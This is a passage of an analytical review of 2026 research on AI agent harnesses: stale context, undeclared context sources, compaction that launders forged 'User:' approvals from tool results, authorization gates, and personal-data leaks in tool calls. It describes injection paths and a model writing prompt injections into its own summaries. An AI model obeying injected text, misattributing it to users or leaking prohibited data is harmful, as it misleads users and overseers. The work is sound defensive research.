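The test is not a fair ranking of the products, however. Shi built the winning tool and designed the test, which used one rename in one project. In this setup, codebase-memory-mcp does not update its index automatically, and Shi queried it before running the manual update that its documentation describes. Its mixed answers would last until someone ran that update, whereas CodeGraph's ended when it refreshed automatically.

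Codetrip's strictness adds delay. After an edit, the median wait for a complete new answer was between 0.75 and 1.2 seconds, depending on the kind of edit. Shi did not separate the delay caused by the rule from ordinary indexing time. He also killed the program at five points during an update, in 300 trials on two projects, and it recovered a complete new revision each time. None of these trials used a language model, so they did not measure how often a mixed answer would lead an agent to make a bad edit.

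### Files that change after the agent reads them

Liu and colleagues tested agents in the benchmark they published with Concord, their system for repairing outdated context. The benchmark's 40 tasks come from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several documents. Before a task begins, they replace one or more of the necessary facts with false ones, for example by changing a year. As soon as the agent has read the false version, their software restores the original file. The agent's context now contains a statement that is no longer in the file, and only the restored fact leads to the right answer.

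Liu and colleagues compared four treatments. The harness gave no signal, added an alert that the file had changed, made the agent look at a before-and-after comparison, or let Concord repair the context. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40:

| Model | No signal | Alert | Comparison | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
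| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when nothing changed, so the questions were not too hard. Without a signal, many wrong answers repeated the false value exactly.

The runs with GLM 5.2 show that an alert helps little because the agent often does not reread the file. The agent reread a file after the alert in 18 tasks and answered 17 of them correctly. In the other 22 tasks it did not, and it answered only 6 correctly. The benefit came from rereading, which a harness can do without asking the model. The before-and-after comparison worked better than the alert, but with Claude Sonnet 5 it used about 1.08 million tokens over the 40 tasks, compared with 0.50 million for Concord.

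Concord got its perfect score under favorable conditions. All the sources were local files, and the prototype could detect every change. The tasks were short and did not test the prototype's weakness with summaries. The results without a signal may look better than they should, because HotpotQA asks about public facts. A model may sometimes have known the true answer from training and ignored the false one in its context.

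### Actions based on an old state

Outdated context is riskier when an agent acts on it than when it only answers a question, because a payment or a deletion may be final. *Mind the Gap*, from August 2025, was an early attempt to measure this risk. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. The researchers labeled 56 of them by hand as vulnerable to a change between the time the agent checks something and the time it acts on it. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

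The defenses had little effect. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. The detector judged pairs of tools by their descriptions alone, so it did not take the user's request into account. With all defenses together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks out of 66.

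TOCTOU-Bench counts opportunities for harm, not actual accidents. In its most useful result, tools that read and act in one operation shortened the average gap between two dependent calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to run between them.

*Atomicity for Agents* tested what happens when the state really does change. The study ran ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed web pages and five real websites, which changed in three ways:

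- The layout changes. A subscription box appears where the agent was about to click.
- The data changes. The agent may buy a ticket for up to 600 dollars, and the price rises from 500 to 700 while it is deciding.
- Something expires. A one-time password becomes invalid before the agent submits it.

All ten agents failed every test with changed data and every test with an expiring step. Seven also failed every layout test. The three that passed the layout tests select page elements by their identity rather than by screen position, so if a box covers a button, their click still goes to the button. This does not protect against a price change, because the button stays the same while the result of clicking it changes.

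The researchers then added a check to one of the failing agents. It records changes to the page while the model is thinking and cancels the action if it finds any. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. The agent failed in every case without the check and in none with it. An instruction in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The check reduced the time in which a page change could go undetected from about ten seconds, while the model was thinking, to 0.13 seconds. It added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

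A failure rate of zero here means that the agent did not carry out the wrong action. The agent may not have finished the task, because the software stops and alerts the user when it detects a change. For example, an agent that stops before submitting an expired password has not logged in. All 14 cases contained a real hazard, so they cannot show how often the check would interrupt harmless work. Rotating advertisements and similar updates can cause needless pauses, according to the study.

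A definition from *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a paper on when agents should look at the screen, would help to separate the two. Let *v*(*a*, *s*) be 1 if action *a* is valid on screen *s*, and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses *a* after seeing screen *o*, and the action takes effect on screen *s′*. The action is stale if

*v*(*a*, *o*) = 1 and *v*(*a*, *s′*) = 0.

A rotating advertisement changes the screen but does not make the action stale. The definition also excludes clicks that were wrong from the start, which a benchmark would otherwise count as timing failures.

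### Memories that new facts make obsolete

In all of these experiments, a program could detect the change by comparing versions. But a memory of a past conversation can become outdated even though the record of that conversation stays the same. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day, then months later mentions having broken a leg. Nobody has edited the earlier conversation, so its digest still matches, and a manifest would correctly list it as the source of the memory. But an assistant that now recommends a cycling route is relying on an outdated fact.

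The STALE benchmark contains 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new statement concerns the same fact as the old one. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change affects the old fact indirectly, as the broken leg does. Each scenario has three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds ("Does the user still commute by cycling?"). Another assumes the old fact is still true, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The last mentions neither fact but asks for something that depends on them, such as a commuting plan for the week.

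The table shows the percentage of correct responses for some of the systems, averaged over both kinds of change:

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

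Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best among the models without added memory software. It usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, but usually accepted the same fact when the question presupposed it. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the exact scores are probably out of date. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a follow-up study, finds that the effect of stale memories depends on a model's size and can reverse as models grow, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

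Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, which store facts from past conversations and search them later. The best of these, LightMem, scored 17.8% with GPT-4o-mini as its model. Its search found the new fact for 77.5% of the questions that were direct or contained a false assumption. Even when the search found the new fact, LightMem failed 99% of the questions with a false assumption. Part of the cause is how it stores memories. When a new fact arrived, LightMem retrieved the conflicting old one in 60.5% of cases, but it identified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory, with nothing to show the model which one was current.

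When CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, stores a new fact, it looks for older memories that the fact might affect, including indirectly, and marks each one as active, stale or unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was smallest on practical requests, where CUPMEM remained well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model assigns the marks, so they are less certain than a digest comparison. A harness could use them to decide which memories to leave out, but it would need to keep the originals in case a mark was wrong.

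### Checks immediately before an action

In work from September 2026, Zheng and colleagues compared version checks with checks of an action's written conditions on sixteen database operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role. Just before each write, another process changed the data. Some changes made the planned action unsafe, and others were harmless. Each method faced the same 3,520 scripted decisions, of which 1,600 involved a harmless change:

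| Check before the write | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Has anything in the database changed? | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record's version changed? | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the written conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

In these cases, the condition check was as safe as the version check and allowed almost twice as many actions. The 80% figure follows from the test's design, in which four fifths of the harmless changes raised the record's version number.

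The condition check missed all five hazards outside the written conditions. The version check stopped three of them, because they changed the record itself. Neither method caught the other two, which were in different tables. In one, a new job starts to depend on a file just before the agent deletes it. Adding a search for dependent jobs to the conditions helped when the new job was already in the database, but not when the two operations overlapped. Only a lock that made one operation wait for the other prevented the deletion in all 100 overlapping trials.

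A similar problem occurred when the software checked authorization in a separate service and then wrote to the database. 9.1% of all decisions ended in an unsafe write because somebody withdrew the permission between the check and the write. The purchasing agent would face this risk if its spending policy and its orders were in different systems.

When the models supplied the version number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when the software kept the number. The small model Phi-4-mini got the number wrong in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The models' stated confidence predicted unsafe actions hardly better than chance, as one would expect when the change is not in the context.

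Models retry a blocked action less often when the software gives them more information about the block. In cases where no retry was safe, the models tried again 48.2% of the time when the software reported only that the version had changed and let them reread a possibly outdated copy. The share was 26.6% when the software attached the current data, 5.2% when it also reported that a condition had failed, and 1.6% when it named the condition. Even with a clear message, the software still has to check every retry.

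*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with a system called ATR. ATR records the conditions that justify an action and, after a change, rechecks only the conditions that the change could affect.

The test covered refunds, repairs to cloud systems and purchasing, with five changes for each. A rule that made the agent start again after any version change redid all the safe actions, and ATR redid none. Neither released an unsafe action. The 210,000 runs repeat the same 15 cases 14,000 times each, so they confirm that the program follows its rules consistently but don't test any further situations. The test used no language model, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the expected results.

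Lyu and colleagues report false alarms for 100% of safe changes under the version rule, and Zheng and colleagues report 80%. The rates differ because every safe change in ATR's test raised a version number, while Zheng and colleagues included some that did not. The difference therefore does not mean that one database is more prone to false alarms than the other.

The results support using both kinds of check. A changed version would trigger a recheck of the conditions, and the action would go ahead if the change affected only fields that the conditions cover. If the change affected anything else, the harness would reload the record and have the model or a person decide again. ATR does roughly this when it has no precise test for a changed input, either making the agent plan again or blocking the action. The combination would have caught the three hazards that the version check stopped, but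 it would also have raised some of the version check's false alarms.

### From test results to deployed systems

A small constructed test can prove that a fault is possible, since one stale answer from a search index or one mixed answer from a code-search tool is enough. Such a test can also show that a mechanism stops the faults it was built to stop. It cannot show how often those faults occur in a working company, because the experimenters choose how often sources change and which changes matter.

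That choice strongly affected Zheng and colleagues' own results. They simulated sixteen processes writing to the database at random times. When they raised the share of harmless writes from 10% to 70% without changing the version check, its false alarms rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempted actions.

Suppose the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a day. For 20 of them, a source changes after the agent reads it but before it places the order, and 2 of those changes make the order wrong. A version check would prevent both bad orders but raise 18 false alarms. If the harness responds by reloading a record, each false alarm adds a few seconds. If every alarm goes to a manager, the company may well switch the check off. Whether the check is worth having depends on how often sources change and how often those changes make an order wrong, and none of the experiments provides either number.

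Perfect scores also need careful interpretation. Even if Concord's 40 tasks were a random sample of real work, succeeding on all of them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger. Several of the tests also come from the winning system's developers, who know which faults it handles.

A test can fail to measure staleness. *ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use changing business data, was meant to vary the age of cached data. However, this setting never reached the part of the system that retrieves the data, so it could not affect the answers. The designers published the mistake because they expect others to repeat it. If the sources in a test never change, no answer can be stale, and every system will appear up to date.

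*EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, has a stricter design. It changes a value only after the agent has received the old one, and it keeps records to prove this. It also runs matched controls that have the same trigger and the same notice of a change, if there is one, but in which the change does not apply to the agent's task. If an agent hesitates just as often in the controls, it is reacting to the notice and not to the facts.

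The manifests could provide better estimates for deployed systems. A harness that records each item's version and digest can compare them with the source when the agent acts, even if it never blocks anything. After a few months, the company would know how often its sources change between the recording and the action, and people could review a sample of those changes to see how many mattered.

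## Audits of agent software: undeclared sources and lost source labels

A company can track the versions of its agents' sources only if it knows what those sources are, and vendors rarely publish a complete list. In September 2026, Li and colleagues at the University of Illinois listed the sources for twelve harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their messaging accounts. They confirmed 282 sources whose content somebody could change. Claude Code had the fewest (15) and OpenClaw the most (41).

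### How the audit worked

A language model had traced the sources in the harnesses' code. Models make mistakes, so Li and colleagues tested the findings by running the software. They modified each harness to log the requests it sent to its model. They then put a random string into the source under test, started the harness and searched the logged request for the string. The string's position in the request showed which role the harness had given it.

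To determine each source's scope, the auditors launched the harness twice in one project and once in another. A string that appeared in all three requests came from a source that applies to all of the user's projects. A string that appeared only in the two requests from the same project came from a project source, and one that vanished or changed after the first launch came from a session source. Ordinary code, not a model, matched the strings, so each confirmed source is a fact about that version of the harness.

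The code analysis produced 463 candidates. Li and colleagues set aside 161 because nobody could put arbitrary text there, for example where the program contains fixed instructions, and they could not build a working test for another 20. The remaining 282 fall into four groups:

| Kind of source | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 97 | 34.4% |
| Skills, tool servers and other third-party components | 79 | 28.0% |
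| Memory and instruction files | 68 | 24.1% |
| Data about the environment or the running session | 38 | 13.5% |

An audit limited to memory files and third-party components would have missed almost half of these sources. About 90% of them apply to a whole project or to all of a user's projects, so text that gets into them outlasts the session.

The inventory is probably a slight undercount. Li and colleagues spent 40 hours listing the sources of Codex and Gemini CLI by hand. They found 30 in Codex and 42 in Gemini CLI, and the model's list contained 28 and 38 of these. They also reviewed the 161 exclusions and judged five wrong. The totals are a poor basis for ranking products because a memory file that a harness can load from two places with different scopes counts as two sources.

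### The same file with different authority

Developers train language models to prioritize some messages over others. OpenAI's interface has five roles, listed here from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If a tool result contradicts the system message, the model should follow the system message. Anthropic's and Google's interfaces have fewer roles but also separate the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own messages and tool results. Ye and colleagues found that models do not always follow these role labels, but the labels remain the harness's main way to indicate how far a model should trust a text.

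Of the 282 confirmed sources, 183 (nearly two thirds) enter the context in the system role, which takes priority over the user's own request. Another 60 enter in the user role, 30 in the tool role and 9 in the assistant role.

Vendors also disagree about what belongs in the system role. Many software projects contain a file of instructions for agents, such as `AGENTS.md`. Codex and Claude Code load this file in the user role, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenClaw and Qwen Code load it in the system role. Most harnesses put skill descriptions in the system role, but Claude Code puts them in the user role. OpenClaw splits its own memory between the two, with a long-term memory file in the system role and dated daily notes in the user role.

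A high rank can be right for a file that only the project's maintainers can edit, but it is risky for one that an outside contributor or the agent itself can write. The model would give the purchasing agent's memory note about the supplier far more weight in a system message than in a tool result. A manifest entry should therefore record the text's message role as well as its source and digest.

### Text that arrives as a side effect

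Some harnesses add information that nobody chose to show the model. When Claude Code starts, it runs several version-control commands and puts their output, including the five most recent commit messages, in the system prompt. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline add the names of files in the working directory. In a shared project, outsiders can write both commit messages and file names. A reviewer who checks only the changed code may not realize that the agent has received these as part of its instructions.

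Reading a file can also bring instructions into an agent's context. When Claude Code opens a file, it loads any instruction files in the same folder and any skills in that folder or the ones above it. A request to summarize a downloaded document can therefore cause Claude Code to load instructions from whoever packaged the download.

OpenClaw has had related problems on a larger scale. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Only 11 concern the context window, but many of the others involve false or missing provenance. OpenClaw receives messages through 15 chat platforms, and 119 advisories concern this interface. Their recurring cause was that OpenClaw identified senders by details that can change on the platform. A manifest built on such details would attribute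 a stranger's message to an authorized person.

Another 28 advisories concern the distribution of plugins and skills. OpenClaw loads a skill's instructions at the start of a session and trusts them as if they came from the operator. One malicious skill worked entirely through its instructions, so OpenClaw's command filter never examined it. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the wider pattern to a design in which each component makes its own trust decisions. One component can therefore ignore a label that another assigned.

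The number of advisories depends heavily on how many people were looking for flaws. OpenClaw had just become very popular, and reports came in waves of 73, 150 and 247. They document software flaws but don't measure how many users were harmed.

### From a possible path to actual harm

Li and colleagues also tested whether text could move from a weaker source to a stronger one, meaning one with a higher role or wider scope. They found 1,761 such pairs of sources. For each pair, they put a harmless test instruction in the weaker source and checked whether the agent copied it into the stronger one. They then removed the original, restarted the agent with an unrelated task and checked whether it loaded the copy and obeyed it. With GPT-5.5, the agents loaded the copied instruction in 1,315 cases and obeyed it in 1,034.

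These figures do not mean that more than half of all agents are likely to be hijacked. The probability of harm is a product of several factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

*P*(harm) = *P*(hostile text is present) × *P*(the agent reads it) × *P*(it reaches the stronger source) × *P*(the agent acts on it)

Li and colleagues placed the text themselves and made sure that the agent would read it, so their results do not show how often either happens in ordinary use. An agent may also obey a harmless instruction, such as adding a greeting to its answer, more readily than a dangerous one. But all the tests used one simple template, and a skilled attacker could adapt the wording to each harness. The audit proves that the paths exist, which is enough reason to close them, but a company cannot use it to calculate its expected losses.

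### A published list of sources

Li and colleagues propose that vendors publish a "context manifest" for each harness, modeled on a software bill of materials, the list of components that some software suppliers give their customers. It would name every source the harness can load, with its role, its scope and the rules for loading it. This kind of manifest describes a product, while the manifests discussed so far describe one prompt. The proposal does not specify a format, but an entry for the purchasing agent's memory file might look like this:

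```
source:      notes from earlier sessions
location:    memory folder in the user's home directory
loaded:      at the start of every session
role:        system
scope:       all projects
written by:  the agent, without approval
```

The entry has no digest because each user's notes differ. The company would learn from the entry that the harness reads such notes, and could then require every prompt's manifest to include an entry for them. A vendor's list could be wrong or out of date, but anyone who can log the outgoing requests could test it with random strings, as the researchers did.

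Outsiders cannot always compile the list. Li and colleagues recovered Claude Code's source code from a debugging file in its public package, but other vendors might not leave such a file. They reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all twelve harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions with mitigations. Li and colleagues do not report that any vendor has agreed to publish a manifest.

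### How compaction erases the source of a statement

Even a declared source can lose its label during compaction, when a model summarizes the conversation. Before compaction, the harness stores each message's role separately from its text. In *Compaction Laundering* (October 2026), Dabirsiaghi, who works at the company Pixee, examined what happens to those roles in nine harnesses.

Five of the harnesses flatten the conversation into one plain string before they summarize it. They put a label such as "User:" in front of each message, but a web page or a file can contain the same characters. Let *F* be the function that flattens a conversation. In conversation *A*, the user approves a supplier. In conversation *B*, the user approves nothing, but a tool result contains the label followed by the same sentence. The two can produce identical strings:

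*F*(*A*) = *F*(*B*)

Zheng and Yang's truncation theorem implies that no summarizer can then treat the two conversations differently. An accurate summarizer makes the problem worse, because it is meant to preserve the user's instructions.

Dabirsiaghi put a false approval into a tool result and ran each harness's real conversion code and summarization prompt with three models, five times each. A language model then judged whether the summary presented the approval as the user's own instruction:

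| Harness | Form of the conversation | Approval attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Plain text with labels | 15 of 15 runs each |
| OpenHands | Plain text with labels | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Plain text with labels | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Separate messages with roles | 0 of 15 each |

The four harnesses in the last row give the summarizer separate messages, so text inside a tool result can't change that result's role. Their summaries often still mentioned the approval, but as something a document contained. Sixty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, still far below the other group's 87 to 100%.

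A further test on pi confirmed that the label was responsible. The summaries attributed the false statement to the user in 87% of cases when it carried the label and in 6% when the same words appeared without it. Summarizing again did not remove the error. In 54 series of five compactions, every statement that entered the first summary was still in the last.

### What an agent does with a false memory

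Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete pi program. The agent read a setup guide that contained a false approval, inspected the setup script and declined to run it. After compaction, the user asked only what came next, and the agent ran the script in three of six sessions. In six control sessions, the guide lacked the false approval. The agent asked for approval in five of them and ran the script before any compaction in the sixth, so the model sometimes does this without being misled.

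The risk fell as the conversations grew longer. When Dabirsiaghi gave the summary to a fresh agent, the agent ran the command in 5 of 5 trials after a conversation of about 26,000 tokens and in 2 of 5 after one of about 263,000. The summary included the false approval every time. Genuine approvals from the user led to the same numbers, so the drop came from the agents being more cautious about a risky command when it was one line in a long summary, not from their detecting the forgery.

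The agent's own written objections offered better protection. In 40 trials where the conversation contained both forged text and a careful refusal by the agent, the agent ran the command only once. Agents that write down why they refused something therefore give the summarizer useful evidence to preserve. A sandbox without network access, or a rule that a person must approve commands, could also have stopped the script in the pi test, but pi omits both by design.

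Agents resisted false restrictions less than false approvals. Dabirsiaghi gave agents a task that required editing a file, along with a summary that placed the file off limits. The agents' plans avoided the file in 98% of cases when the user had actually stated the restriction, 92% when it came from a tool result, and 6% when there was no restriction. In a code review, a false restriction could make an agent skip the file with the security flaw. Two of the three harnesses tested do not actually flatten conversations, so their results only show what would happen if they did.

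### Repairing the summary

The simplest repair is to escape any label inside a tool result, altering it so that nobody can mistake it for a real one. *F*(*A*) and *F*(*B*) would then differ. Dabirsiaghi expects this to lower the error rate to roughly the 6% measured without a label but did not test it in the harnesses. Keeping messages and roles separate, as four harnesses already do, avoids the problem altogether. Dabirsiaghi filed security advisories with the developers of the other five.

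A harness can also check the finished summary, because it still has the user's original messages in memory. Suppose the purchasing agent's summary includes the statement that the user approved a supplier for 10,000 euros. Ordinary code compares this statement with everything the user wrote and with the untrusted text. If the statement is closer to a sentence in a ticket than to any of the user's messages, the code keeps it but stops attributing it to the user.

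At the recommended setting, this check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of 324 legitimate statements. A stricter setting caught 82% but demoted 9%, and a looser one caught 56% and demoted none. Requiring an exact match with the user's words was useless in practice because good summaries paraphrase, so it demoted 72 to 100% of the legitimate content. Adding a warning against injected instructions to the summarization prompt stopped only 13 to 25% of the false attributions.

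The 77% would probably be lower against a determined attacker. Dabirsiaghi wrote the test texts before the check existed, and an attacker who knew about the check could imitate the user's wording. The 2% is also uncertain because the legitimate statements came from only four sessions.

### Trusted policies that go missing

Compaction can also remove or alter a genuine instruction. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete release files only if a specific verification succeeds. By the time the agent acts, the harness may have dropped this policy to save space. A summary may have weakened it to "clean up files when appropriate", or the policy may remain but refer to the wrong object.

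Santos-Grueiro measured how the position of a policy affects its survival. The experiment replayed the recorded lengths of real agent conversations, with 1,672 snapshots from the AutoGen framework and 324 from OpenHands, and simulated different amounts of available space. It expressed the pressure on that space as

*ρ* = tokens competing for space / tokens available

Policies in a protected part of the context survived at every *ρ* from 0.5 to 3. Policies stored as ordinary conversation history fared worse. One AutoGen setting dropped them once *ρ* reached 0.75, and another preserved 43% of them at 0.5 and none at 3. In OpenHands, one method of shortening the history removed the policies and another weakened them.

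The highest *ρ* in the original conversations was well below these levels, at 0.044 in AutoGen and 0.113 in OpenHands. The experiment therefore shows how the software behaves under pressure but doesn't measure how often that pressure occurs. In a separate test of 90 model runs, no agent proposed an unsafe action, even where the policy was missing or damaged. A missing policy removes a safeguard, but the model may still behave well without it.

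Precedence rules, like lack of space, can keep instructions out of an agent's context. Li and colleagues found that Codex loads an override file, if there is one, instead of the project's usual instructions. In their demonstration, an automated Codex reviewer approved a security flaw when the proposed code change included an override file, but reported the flaw when the file was absent.

A coverage check cannot detect any of these losses, because it examines only the text that is present. Every byte of a prompt can have a correct entry in the manifest while the spending policy is missing. A checker therefore also needs a list *R* of the policies that apply to the task. If *M* is the set of items in the manifest, the requirement is

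*R* ⊆ *M*

A digest for each policy would also expose a weakened paraphrase.

Before assembling the prompt, the harness should check that the whole set of active policies fits in the space reserved for it. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases in which the trusted policies alone might exceed that space. A design that copied the active policies word for word continued with an incomplete set in 25 cases, without warning. With the check added, it stopped in all 25. The task then waits until somebody shortens the policies or makes more room.

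### When a summary counts as the user's request

Some security software decides what an agent may do by reading the user's request. If the user asks the purchasing agent to buy paper from one supplier, the software permits an order from that supplier and blocks payments to anyone else. Progent, one such program, reads the request from the position of the latest user message. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows why this method fails after compaction.

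They recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. In every one, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight other harnesses does the same. Codex keeps roles separate in the summarizer's input, which protected it in Dabirsiaghi's test, but it gives the whole summary the user's role. An authorizer that uses a message's role to identify its source therefore treats the summary as the user's own words.

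In one experiment, a user told a banking agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice gave a different account number but contained no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Fei and colleagues generated Progent's policy from that summary, it permitted payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 generated the policy, the share was 59%. A policy generated from the user's own messages never permitted the payment.

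Newer summarizers do recognize obvious attacks. They flagged the attacker's account in 219 of 220 summaries when it came with an injected instruction, but they rarely flagged it when it appeared as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical bound. Let *P*ₗ be the distribution of everything the system reads when a legitimate source wrote a certain record, and *P*ₐ the distribution when an attacker wrote it. If the system sees only text, its probabilities of accepting the record, *p*ₗ and *p*ₐ, satisfy

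*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV(*P*ₗ, *P*ₐ)

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If an attacker perfectly copies the format and typical values of genuine rent notices, the distance is 0, and the system will accept the forgeries exactly as often as the genuine notices.

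Misattribution can happen without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a user's report from 31 August 2026 that a Codex summary had presented the assistant's own plan as an authorization from the user. They also cite an OpenAI notice of 16 September, *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries*, about a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries. In that case the summarizer itself produced the unreliable text, so cleaning up tool results would not have prevented it.

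### A separate record of the user's own words

Fei and colleagues' repair gives the agent and the authorizer different texts. The agent continues to read the summary, while the authorizer receives only the user's messages, word for word. When message *i* arrives in session *s*, the harness computes a code with a secret key *K*, called a witness:

*wᵢ* = MAC*ₖ*(*s*, *i*, origin, text)

At each compaction, trusted code copies all witnessed messages and computes another code over the complete, ordered list. Before the authorizer reads the list, a gate verifies the codes and checks that the messages are numbered from 1 to *m* without gaps, where *m* is the number of messages that have arrived. If any check fails, the authorizer permits no actions.

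The witnesses prevent an attacker from adding a forged message, and the code over the list prevents them from repeating or reordering genuine ones. The count detects deletions. For example, if a user orders paper and then cancels, an attacker could delete the cancellation, and every remaining message would still be authentic.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate on 40 attacked sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data:

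| Authorizer reads | Agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, without compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

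The gate stopped the attacks that compaction had made possible. The one attack that succeeded despite the gate also succeeded without compaction. Agents completed more tasks when the harness labeled the summary as a tool result, and more still when they read only the user's messages. However, the sessions were short and used an older model, GPT-4o mini, and an agent in the middle of a long project could hardly do without a summary.

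OpenAI has adopted a simpler fix in Guardian, the part of Codex that reviews risky actions. A change on 31 August preserved Guardian's evidence across compaction, and another on 15 October made Guardian attribute summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues edited saved summaries to falsely describe a payment as something the user wanted. Guardian approved 5 of 33 such payments before the October change and none of 33 after it.

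They also built their own filter on the same principle, and within a single running program it gave the authorizer the same text as the gate did. But when the harness reloaded messages from a file that the agent could edit, the filter accepted old messages that an attacker had copied back in, while the gate rejected them. A company that keeps the user's messages where the agent cannot write needs no secret codes, but session and memory files often lack this protection.

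Nobody has yet built the gate into a production harness, and it protects only what the user explicitly said. If the user writes "pay the amount on the invoice", the amount comes from a document, and the authorizer can distinguish a genuine invoice from a perfect forgery only if somebody has authenticated its source.

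## Measurements of how much agents disclose

A test that counts improper disclosures needs a rule for telling them from proper ones. Most such tests of agents take this rule from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under the theory, a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transfer, such as a promise of confidentiality. Changing any one of them can make a proper flow improper. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, give the example of medical details that are proper to share with a health app but not with a restaurant-booking service.

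### Permission to read and permission to send

Ordinary access control sets in advance which resources a user or program may open, but it does not cover what happens to the data afterwards. Similarly, a tool permission allows an agent to call a tool without limiting what the agent puts into the call.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* expresses the missing check as a function with five inputs:

allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*)

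Here *s* is the source of the data, *d* the value, *p* the purpose, *r* the recipient and *f* the field of the tool call that would contain the value. A violation occurs when *d* is in the model's context, the model puts it into *f*, and the function returns "false". For the supplier's account number in the earlier example, the function would return "true" for the bank and "false" for the freight company.

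### Private values in tool calls

*The Claws in Plain Sight*, published in August 2026, tested how often models break such a rule under pressure. Five models each prepared a tool call for a neutral product offer. Their context included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The test's rules prohibited including any of these details in the call, but its form had slots for all four. Most sessions also included an untrusted memo demanding the details. There were six levels of pressure, ranging from no memo to a supposed order from a compliance manager.

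The researchers combined these with four levels of privacy instruction. Each model faced all 24 combinations once, and a session counted as a leak if at least one of the four values appeared in the call. The table gives the number of leaks, with six sessions in each cell except the totals:

| Model | No instruction | General rule to minimize data | The four fields prohibited | Prohibition overrides memos | Total of 24 |
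|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Half of the 120 sessions leaked, and a leaking session disclosed 3.25 of the four values on average. Leaks in the sessions without an instruction were not disobedience, because the model had not been told the rule, but 40 of the 90 sessions with an instruction also leaked. The strictest instruction stopped the leaks from both DeepSeek models and made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had only six sessions under each instruction condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The results also make Claude Haiku 4.5 look better than it was, because the software could read a call in only 14 of its 24 replies and counted the other ten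 as free of leaks.

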